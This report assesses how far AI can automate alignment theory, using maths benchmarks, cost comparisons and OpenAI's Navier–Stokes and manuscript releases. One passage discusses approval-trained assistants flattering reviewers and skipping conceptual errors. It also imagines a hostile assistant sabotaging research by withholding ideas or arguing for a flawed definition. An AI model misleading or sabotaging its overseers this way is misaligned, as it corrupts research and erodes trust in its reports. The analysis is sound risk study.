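Africa lists five things that make a task quick to automate: easy verification, a clear specification, fast feedback, plenty of training data, and few fields of knowledge to combine. Formulating a problem rates poorly on nearly all of them, while proving a result rates well, especially when a proof assistant can check the proof.

Progress since March fits this pattern. Africa reported a best score of 37.5 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, up from about 10 percent a few months earlier. He guessed that automating well-specified theory might lag automating experimental machine learning by 6 to 12 months. In September, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of that tier. Differences between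 the two sets of problems can't explain so large a jump. Formulation has no comparable score, and Africa asked his readers to tell him of any good benchmark for it. The belief that AI is improving slowly at formulation therefore rests mostly on researchers' impressions.

Philosophers and theorists may also not be the only people who need conceptual skill. Another comment on the essay gives an example from biology, where two ways of measuring how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain signalling chemicals gave about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. The commenter attributes the discrepancy to a false assumption about what one of the methods was measuring, which takes conceptual thought to notice. Companies that want AI to do biology will therefore pay to make it better at this kind of thinking, and alignment theorists could benefit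 without paying for the training.

The commenter doubts that training on checkable results would be enough to produce the skill, except by luck. Ruthenis, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, thinks that enough training on a well-defined problem should in principle produce whatever new concepts it requires, but that the amount of compute matters. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more hopeful, arguing that AI can plausibly mimic whatever lets people know things about philosophy. That is a reason to expect success eventually, but it gives little indication of what will happen in the next year or two, the period Africa's forecast covers.

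Carlsmith thought in 2025 that the best AI models were already decent at philosophy, and better than most smart undergraduates. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he worries more about whether AI systems will be disposed to do good philosophy than whether they will be capable of it. A model might then formulate good problems without anyone being able to tell them from its bad ones. The shortage would then be in judging formulations, and a more capable model might not relieve it.

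### Using checkable research to automate the rest

Carlsmith proposes a way around the shortage of judgement. Developers would first automate the research that experiments and formal methods can check. They would then use this automated labour to find out how people can evaluate conceptual research, both with AI help and by studying the AI systems that produce it. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* calls the general approach "epistemic bootstrapping", which means starting with what people can verify and extending from there.

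Most of his detailed suggestions are experiments. In one, researchers withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training data. Physicists who do not know string theory then try to reach those results with the model's help. If they succeed, that way of getting help deserves more trust in cases where nobody knows the answer. In another, researchers plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people notice them. In a third, researchers train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check. The results would give evidence about how it would do on even harder problems.

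These designs could be adapted to alignment theory. Researchers could give mathematicians from other fields a flawed early draft of a conjecture, withhold the correction from them and the model, and count how many find the flaw with and without AI help. The experiment would cost little, but it would need a supply of drafts with known flaws, and a field of a few dozen people produces few of them.

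Carlsmith admits that these experiments are harder in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, because the truth is harder to establish and people agree less about which work is good. He also doubts that help with evaluation can make up for every lack of expertise. A large team of average online workers would probably fail to judge a new paper in string theory, even if AI systems split the task into small parts and debated the difficult points. Under the proposal, a funder who wants more theory would also have to pay for a lot of experimental research before theory benefits.

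The plan becomes harder if the assistant is not trustworthy. Even without hidden aims, an assistant trained on human approval may learn to mislead people by writing arguments that flatter its reviewers' assumptions. The commenter with the biology example reports that language models have done this, sometimes approving an explanation without mentioning a basic conceptual confusion in it. The same commenter points out that people can usually confirm that an idea is missing once a model identifies it, but they have no way to confirm a model's report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answers that developers face much the same problem when they ask AI for ideas in other fields, so they have commercial reasons to solve it.

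An AI deliberately working against its operators could do more damage, by withholding its best ideas or building a persuasive case for a bad definition. Scientists' good record of judging each other's work is only limited reassurance, because they have seldom faced deliberate sabotage. Carlsmith thinks that experiments and formal methods leave much less room for sabotage than verbal argument does. Lean should reject an invalid proof whoever wrote it. In the off-switch example, a hostile assistant would therefore do better to supply a valid proof and argue for a definition of $D$ that omits copying. Theorists would have to scrutinize the definitions more closely than they would a colleague's, which would use up some of the time that the proofs had saved.

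### How much judgement a result needs

Even if every useful result needs some human judgement, the amount needed per result could fall a lot. Kumar's main reply to the commenters is that when proofs take less effort, researchers can test more definitions and so find good concepts faster. He expects string theorists to test sets of axioms with much less effort, game theorists to compute how players would behave in more general settings, and moral philosophers to see what their theories imply. He admits that interpreting this evidence is harder, and less well understood, than in pure mathematics.

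Suppose a theorist has 20 candidate definitions of "pursuing a goal", only one of which is sound, and needs five hours to judge each. Judging them all takes 100 hours. An AI research assistant then proves that 15 of the bad ones have consequences the theorist has already ruled out, such as attributing goals to a falling rock. That leaves five to judge, which takes 25 hours. The time saved depends on the theorist's list of unacceptable consequences, and a definition that fails in a way nobody has thought of will stay among the five. If none of the 20 is sound, the theorist finds out sooner but still has to think of a better definition.

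Africa's own forecast is consistent with a gain of this size. He expects AI to work as a sparring partner that proposes, say, 20 formalisations for a researcher to evaluate, and he estimates about a twofold improvement. That would be substantial for a field with so few people.

Some judgements about how to formulate a problem also contribute to many results. Once ARC had stated its problem about random networks, people who had taken no part in formulating it could work on solutions. Because this judgement is needed once per problem, a problem that leads to fifty useful theorems requires much less of it per theorem than a problem that leads to one. The commenters would answer that alignment theory does not yet have many problems of the first kind, and on the current evidence they are probably right.

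Another reply is that theorists' judgement is not very reliable either. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, who observed that people had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Christiano without working out who was right, although both were honest. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes the broader claim that human institutions rarely make steady intellectual progress without verification that even a fool could follow. *AI alignment at which abstraction level* estimates that any complex system is nearly 100 percent likely to be incorrect if nobody has formally verified it.

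This reply lowers the standard for AI, which would only need to judge as well as fallible experts do. It also makes AI's progress harder to measure, because the experts who would grade its judgement disagree with each other. But it gives funders little reassurance. If experts often fail to notice that a definition is wrong, the field may need more judgement per result than it uses now, perhaps from several people working independently.

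Africa concludes that AI will not be able to replace people's judgement about formalisations within 18 months, a forecast that runs to September 2027. He advises funders to stop paying for implementation capacity and to invest heavily in researchers with good judgement and in tools that multiply their output. The advice about implementation follows from his forecast, and developments in mathematics have since supported it. The advice about researchers is harder to act on, because people who can formulate alignment problems are the hardest for the field to produce. He suggests hiring large numbers of them, but with low confidence. He and Kumar agree about tools, so their positions are closer in practice than they first appear.

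### Observations that would count for each side

Africa says some developments would change his forecast. One is a tool that quickly derives testable predictions from a formalisation, so that researchers could judge it partly by experiment. Another is a sudden general improvement in reasoning, after which research taste might turn out to be something a machine can search for.

Blind comparisons could provide more direct evidence. If theorists who did not know the source preferred an AI system's definitions to their colleagues', and other researchers went on to build on them, it would be hard to maintain that formulation needs scarce people. Building on a definition is better evidence than preferring it, because an assistant could win the preference by being persuasive. Theorists could also name, in advance, a well-posed problem whose solution would change their research. If AI solved it and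 they did change course, the claim that almost no such problems exist would look much weaker, though it would look stronger if they carried on as before.

One commenter under Kumar's post suggested that problems AI failed to solve and people later solved would be a sign that AI was good at proofs but poor at concepts. This evidence will be slow to appear, and it depends on people continuing to work on problems that AI has failed to solve. A growing stock of machine-proved theorems that no theorist uses would be quicker to observe and would also support the argument for scarcity. So would research agendas that still lacked precise questions in late 2027, after proofs had been easy to produce for a year or more.

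If theorists who read the same set of definitions disagreed about which ones captured the concern, a low score for AI on any of these tests would be weak evidence about its ability. Researchers would first need to measure how much theorists agree, using definitions that people wrote.

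## Tests on set mathematical problems and what a solution costs

Solving problems is the easiest of a theorist's five tasks to test, because a tester can set a well-posed problem and check the answer. The tests FrontierMath Tier 4, First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős do this with research-level mathematics. None was designed around alignment theory, but they measure how good AI models have become at this one task. The last two also include enough spending data to estimate what a solution costs.

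### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred unpublished problems that the research group Epoch AI runs with OpenAI's support. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A model can run short Python programs before it submits a single answer of a stated type, which Epoch compares with the correct one. The model does not have to submit a proof, so it can get credit for a correct answer reached by an incomplete argument.

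Tier 4 began with 50 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that the best model solved about 5 percent of them in July 2025 and that GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 percent. According to QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, missing about one problem, and Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

The figures of 5 and 97.6 percent come from different sets of problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI then corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which left 43, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that scores rose for all models but their ranking stayed similar. The errors had therefore probably caused Epoch to reject correct answers.

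The corrections explain only a small part of the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had solved three of the original problems and been right about all 12 that Epoch later corrected, it would have scored only 15 out of 43, or 35 percent. Another reason to doubt the rise is that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch originally used for scoring, along with their solutions. But a model that missed only about one problem must also have solved nearly all the problems in the corrected set that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI.

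### First Proof

First Proof asks for complete proofs. Eleven mathematicians, including Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, started it in February 2026 with ten questions from their own unpublished research. They already had proofs of at most five pages, which they kept encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions.

The organisers did not enforce rules or grade the answers in this first round, so its results rest on informal discussion among mathematicians. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available models confidently produced proofs for all ten questions in the organisers' own trials, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and thought five or six of its proofs were probably correct. However, human experts had worked alongside the model, and other mathematicians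 found possible holes in at least one of the proofs.

The later rounds provide better evidence. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in which the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. About thirty experts then refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. The most successful was ProofCouncil, a harness (software that calls AI models many times and checks their work) built mainly by researchers at ETH Zürich. It solved six, according to its developers' paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026).

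Referees often found that the systems proved routine steps in detail and glossed over the hardest ones. The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Three of them solved a problem about folded strips by adapting the problem author's proof of a related theorem, and none properly credited him. On another problem, one system found a new approach that impressed the referees.

In October 2026, the organisers ran a third round, with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, without a harness, solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, which now used Astra among other models, solved nine for $1,888. Every problem was solved by at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a review of AI in formal mathematics, warns against pooling the second and third rounds because the problems and the scoring changed.

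### FrontierMath Erdős

The First Proof problems all had known solutions, but *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on problems that nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, maintains a website of problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. At a minimum, a human solution had to be one that would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

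The resulting test has 68 conjectures, each stated in Lean. A model gets one attempt at each, and must prove or disprove it in Lean within 72 hours and for no more than $300. It has no internet access but can use a stored library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

In the official run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs for $218 and proved one about the prime factors of sums for $247. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using varied set-ups and usually larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems, one of them by disproving a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". Computing cost more than $220,000 in total.

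Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs in October.

### The price of a solved problem

The official Erdős run cost about $37,000. Epoch had set a limit of $300 for each of 68 conjectures, which would have capped the cost at $20,400, or $10,200 for each of the two problems it counted as solved. But Astra's prices were not yet public, so Epoch tracked spending at an older model's rates, and the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. The run also solved a third problem, which Epoch did not count because the solution cost $405, more than the limit. Including it, the run cost about $12,000 per solution. All attempts, including those outside the official run, cost more than $44,000 for each of the five problems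 solved.

| Test and system | Spending | Problems solved | Price per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, October 2026, GPT-6 Astra alone | $36 | 7 of 10 | $5 |
| First Proof, October 2026, ProofCouncil | $1,888 | 9 of 10 | $210 |
| First Proof, second round, ProofCouncil | $3,186 | 6 of 10 | $531 |
| Erdős set, official run | Up to $20,400 | 2 of 68 | $10,200 |
| Erdős set, all attempts | More than $220,000 | 5 of 68 | More than $44,000 |

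These prices differ so much partly because the First Proof organisers knew that every problem had a short proof. Alignment theorists do not know this about their own conjectures, some of which may be false, so the Erdős prices are probably the better guide. Alignment problems could be cheaper to solve than Bloom's because far fewer people have tried them, but they could also be more expensive because a model has only a small literature to draw on. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026) reports that Lauren Williams, a First Proof organiser, said the unsolved problems in the second round were not necessarily harder, just further from published work.

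Most of the money spent on the Erdős problems went to failed attempts. Epoch's successful attempts, including repeated solutions of the same problem, cost about $4,600 in total, or 2 percent of the spending. The cheapest successful attempts at each of the five solved problems cost about $1,600 in total, so a funder who had known which five Astra could solve could have bought the solutions for little more than $300 each on average.

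Prices based only on successes can be very misleading. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the tokens needed to solve ten problems in August would cost roughly $2,000. That is about $200 a problem, but a funder would also need to know how many other problems OpenAI had tried.

### Comparison with a theorist's salary

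At the Alignment Research Center's advertised salaries of $150,000 to $400,000, $10,200 pays for roughly one to four weeks of a theorist's time, and $44,000 pays for six to fifteen weeks. Mathematicians have given most of Bloom's problems a great deal of attention over several decades, so few theorists would expect to solve one in fifteen weeks. Compute looks much cheaper than people for solving alone, at least on the problems that AI can solve.

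The second round of First Proof allows a more direct comparison because contributors recorded how long their own proofs took. Three mathematicians needed four to five weeks for a problem about a random differential equation, and ProofCouncil solved it for $313. Larry Guth of MIT proved a result in geometry in about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it. ProofCouncil spent $951 on that problem without solving it, and no other system made substantial progress either. The time a person needs to solve a problem is evidently a poor predictor of what it will cost to solve with AI.

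The comparison also leaves out the work that people did before the models started. Bloom chose the problems. Contributors to an open-source library had already written 50 of the Lean statements, and Epoch used AI to write the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. Some of the original problems were not well-posed, so he picked the version that best matched the original intent.

Even in pure mathematics, this step can leave a specification gap. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set of numbers, which can be defined in several ways. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version is still open.

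Well-posed problems also have a rough market price. AI companies have occasionally paid mathematicians about $5,000 for each problem they contribute to a test, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). That is about half the price of a solution in the official Erdős run. But test problems only have to be hard for AI, and a problem whose solution would help with alignment would probably cost more because few people can formulate one.

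Checking a proof can cost more than producing it. In the second round of First Proof, GPT-5.5 Pro wrote its proofs for about $12 each. Thirty referees then met for two days to assess 39 proofs. If they worked full days, each proof took about a day and a half of expert time, worth roughly $900 to $2,400 at the Alignment Research Center's salaries.

Lean removes most of this work, but writing a proof in Lean can be a large project in itself. An OpenAI model settled a well-known Erdős problem about distances between points with an 18-page written proof. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library did not yet include, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Proofs in alignment theory could run into the same problem if they rely on mathematics that the library lacks.

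People must also understand a solution before they can build on it. Bloom considers one of Astra's five proofs the most difficult and expects mathematicians to need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research. A theorist who solves a problem usually gains some of that understanding along the way, but a funder who buys a proof has to pay someone to develop that understanding.

### Whether more money keeps buying solutions

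Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more money produces more solutions. For two of the five problems, only one of Astra's three attempts succeeded, and four of its successful attempts cost more than $300. But Epoch's additional attempts cost roughly $200,000 and added only three solved problems to the official two, or about $67,000 for each new problem. Astra had already solved one of those three in the official run, but slightly over the cost limit.

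Astra seems to have solved the easier problems in the set first. It solved the graph problem in all six attempts and the prime-factor problem in all four. It also made 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures, an average of about three each, and solved none. It may still be able to solve some of these, since a model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail three times in a row about 30 percent of the time. Even so, the next five solutions would probably cost more than the first five with the same model.

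Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques. He chose these 68 to avoid such problems, and estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August. The First Proof organisers also screened their problems for the second round, and dropped two whose answers followed quickly from published results. But the limits on proof length excluded research that needs a long argument.

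Better models have so far made more difference than bigger budgets. Astra solved two of the Erdős conjectures with a $300 limit, while four other models solved none with the same limit. By the end of October, the number of solved conjectures had risen from Epoch's five to 17, but nobody can calculate what the new solutions cost without knowing how many attempts failed. A funder with a fixed list of hard problems might do better to make a cheap attempt at each one whenever a new model appears than to spend heavily on repeated attempts with the current model.

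### The other four tasks

A high score on these tests is evidence that a model can solve problems and, to some extent, check proofs, since it has to find the errors in its own Lean proofs. The tests don't measure whether it can choose or formulate problems or judge whether the results matter. *First Proof*, the paper that introduced the first round, limits that test to the "final and most well-specified stage" of research. Abouzaid and colleagues consider new conjectures and definitions at least as important as proofs, but have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce useful ones.

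Adamczewski and Bloom make the same distinction, and quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it. If alignment theorists' work is similar, the benefit of cheap proofs depends on how many precise statements they can supply. At October's prices, running GPT-6 Astra cost less than $4 per First Proof problem, so a theorist could try dozens of versions of a conjecture for less than an hour of their own time costs, if checking the results did not take much longer.

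## Reports from AI-assisted mathematical research

Research involves picking a problem, deciding which partial results to pursue and making sense of the answer. Tests with set problems don't measure any of these. Reports on research projects show what AI can do at its best, but not how often it does so, because companies announce their successes and mathematicians seldom write up the weeks when a model was no help.

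### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Settling A or B requires a proof that flows stay smooth when no outside force acts on them, while C and D can be settled by proving that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that AI agents running on an unreleased model had proved C, and with it D.

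The theorem covers every positive viscosity. It provides a smooth force and a fluid velocity $u$ that is zero at time 0 and stays smooth until time 1. The fluid's energy remains bounded, but its top speed does not:

$$\sup_{t<1}\|u(\cdot,t)\|_{L^2}<\infty, \qquad \limsup_{t\uparrow 1}\|u(\cdot,t)\|_{L^\infty}=\infty.$$

*Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out that the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem without an outside force are still open. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), those are the versions most people mean when they refer to the problem.

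OpenAI's staff made most of the strategic choices. On 1 September, they heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay problems, and they set their agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. About 100 agents took roughly 50 hours to solve an easier problem, about breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, in the case with no outside force. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Clay problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version.

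The agents found the proof, but the Clay Institute had formulated the problem 26 years earlier, and people decided where to direct the effort. Mathematicians had also brought the problem close to a solution. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method for producing breakdown with a rough force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, extended the method to smooth forces after about a year's work with Claude and Codex. They published their proof for the Euler equations the day before OpenAI's announcement. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone had expected this Clay problem to be the next one solved (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

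Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If that data did help, the agents may have been less independent of the human work than the announcement implies.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an outside guess of about $1 million for computing. OpenAI executives told reporters that the project cost millions, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge put the cost at about $15 million. Even the lowest estimate would pay a theorist at the top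 of the Alignment Research Center's salary range for two and a half years.

### What the Lean check established

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean version of the proof gave mathematicians confidence in the result from the first day. Two weeks later, mathematicians told NPR they believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

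In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof and the written proof are different arguments. One lemma in the written proof controls the first $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs $m+5$ because it sums a different series. A later estimate of how pressure moves energy around also differs in both its statement and its proof. These mismatches do not make the theorem false, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But Lean has checked only its own version, so the written one could still contain an error.

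They illustrate the danger with a school-level claim, that the polynomial $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge -1$. They gave Astra a false proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for a Lean version. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might go on believing the wrong factorisation.

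The formal statement here is exactly what its author meant, so this is different from a specification gap. The mismatch is in the argument, which matters whenever other researchers want to reuse its steps. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

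Refereeing takes much longer than a Lean check, and nobody had published a refereed verification by 12 September. Other mathematicians have since written a two-part paper that cites OpenAI's manuscript and covers the same type of breakdown, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* and *Part II* (2026). If their construction holds up, it will further support the result.

### The 722 manuscripts

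On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Exceptions included a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up people edited for readability.

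OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. If the claim is true, this approach takes far fewer resources and much less human direction than the Navier–Stokes effort did. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating the claim as unverified until other people can use the model (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

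The model's success rate can't be found by dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems, which gives about 9 percent. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that a family can include several results and that OpenAI published only those it judged significant. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Outsiders could then estimate which kinds of problem are worth paying to run a model on.

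Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 others, some to repair proofs or correct statements, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expects readers to find more errors.

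About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, and worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. OpenAI's release also supplied many of the solutions that Epoch AI counted in October for Bloom's set of Erdős problems. Those solutions are good evidence that some of the work is correct and hard, but they cover only a few of the 372 families.

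It isn't clear who chose all the problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because they were so specific or because the answers went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed those questions itself. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this. Who posed the questions matters more for alignment theory than more proofs would, because a model that invents questions experts find interesting would be doing some of the choice and formulation that Africa expects people to keep doing. Without the prompts, nobody outside the company can tell whether this happened.

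OpenAI has since announced more results, with even less material for outsiders to check. On 26 October, it claimed to have a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically consistent, which would solve part of another Clay problem. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. A funder can learn almost nothing from the claim until others can read the proof.

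### Projects led by mathematicians

Mathematicians have also used AI models on problems they chose and understood themselves. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), a paper on fluids in porous material, includes an unusually clear account of who did what. Its first two authors also did the work on the Euler equations that preceded OpenAI's announcement.

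The mathematicians first had Claude identify the key elements of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's proof and reproduce the argument. They then supplied their own ideas for adapting it to a smoother force and a different space. Claude and Codex wrote most of the text and kept track of the many constants and the order in which the argument fixes them. Claude's first version stayed close to the old proof and was too complicated. The mathematicians simplified it with their own ideas, some inspired by another area of research on fluid equations.

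In this case, AI did much of the reading, writing and bookkeeping, while people supplied the new direction and noticed that the first proof was clumsier than necessary, both of which required deep knowledge of the subject. The account supports the productivity claim, that AI help lets each expert produce more, but gives little reason to think that a newcomer could have done the same with the same models. It also comes from people who were already leading experts on the problem, so it cannot show how the models would have performed with weaker direction.

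Released models can also provide such help. Meta reported that mathematicians using its Muse Spark model through an ordinary chat window had co-written six papers solving five open problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge progressed slowly for most of a year, then sped up sharply in mid-August with help from several Anthropic and OpenAI models. That suggests better models can suddenly make an existing collaboration much faster, although the pair may also have reached an easier stage of the problem.

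### Solutions and new concepts

Besides solutions, alignment theorists need concepts, such as a definition of what it means for a program to pursue a goal. People disagree about whether AI mathematics has produced any concepts.

Sceptics argue that AI models succeed by recombining techniques that people have already developed. Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, describes the models as systematically and patiently exploring techniques and corners of problems that most mathematicians would find too exhausting. Ten earlier OpenAI results, from August, give this view some support. OpenAI had chosen problems whose main results, it said, had seen no progress for at least a decade. One problem concerned soficity, roughly the question of whether finite permutations can approximate every infinite group. But the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told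 Scientific American that two recent papers by people showed the field had not been stuck on this problem.

But recombination is a poor test of originality, because human mathematicians do it too. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Scientific American, "Nothing in math is totally without precedent." A stricter test is whether a result overturns what experts believed or gives them something they can use elsewhere.

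Some results from 2026 pass the first part of that test. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points in a plane. For decades, mathematicians believed that a square grid was essentially the best arrangement. In *OpenAI Just Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem. Should Mathematicians Be Worried?*, Breaking Math describes how an OpenAI model found a better one. In October, OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Experts have the text of that proof but are still working out what it means.

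There is also some early evidence that researchers can reuse parts of a proof that was not written for them. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* takes the coordinates that OpenAI's agents used for the collapsing vortex and applies them to a fluid flow solution from 1998. This is a modest example, because coordinates of this general type are an old tool in fluid mechanics.

None of these cases includes a new definition or theory that mathematicians have widely adopted. Adoption would take more than a few months, so this is weak evidence that AI cannot produce one. Litt thinks AI abilities may stay uneven. If he is right, models could become much better at proofs while remaining mediocre at conceptual work, and a funder should not use success at proofs to predict success at conceptual work.

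Benjamin Collas, a mathematician, goes further and regards proofs as a by-product of mathematical understanding. In his view, getting proofs directly would leave mathematicians without that understanding. Fields Medalist Terence Tao has a related worry. He thinks that knowing why an approach worked often matters more to mathematics than the answer, and that AI companies rarely disclose the failed approaches that often lead to later breakthroughs. Experts accept the Navier–Stokes proof, for example, but have so far struggled to learn from it.

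The objection is weaker for counterexamples. A better arrangement of points disproves the old belief even if nobody understands how the model found it. The same would be true of a counterexample to a bad definition in alignment theory.

### The burden of expert review

A funder who could buy hundreds of manuscripts would then need people to read them. As an illustration, suppose that each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts takes an expert 20 hours to check. The total is

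$$722 \times 20 = 14{,}440 \text{ hours},$$

or about eight working years of 1,800 hours each. The field of mathematics can absorb that, because it has many thousands of researchers. A field of fifty alignment theorists would have to stop all other work for about seven weeks.

Twenty hours may be too low an estimate for many of the manuscripts. First Proof's referees needed up to a day and a half per proof, even for questions with known solutions. Many of the October manuscripts are also badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age reported that another mathematician found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

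Lean removes only part of this work. Suppose a Lean proof cuts the expert's time on a manuscript from 20 hours to five. The expert would still have to read the statement, check its definitions and decide whether the result matters. If 42 percent of the manuscripts had Lean proofs, the total would fall to about 9,900 hours, or five and a half years. If all of them did, it would fall to 3,610 hours, or two years. The remaining time is mostly spent on judgement, which a funder cannot reduce by paying for more Lean proofs. Researchers who want to reuse an argument must also either check that the Lean version matches it, as the Navier–Stokes case shows, or learn it from the Lean code.

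Experts can save more time by reading only the relevant manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and considered only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If sorting takes half an hour per manuscript and readers keep the same proportion, the total without Lean is about 3,700 hours, close to the total if every manuscript had a Lean proof. But this sorting also takes expertise, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of summaries, about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

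AI models could do some of the sorting, though it is unclear how far to trust them. The mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". The model may have found a real error or failed to follow a stronger model's proof. An expert would have to read the proof to find out which.

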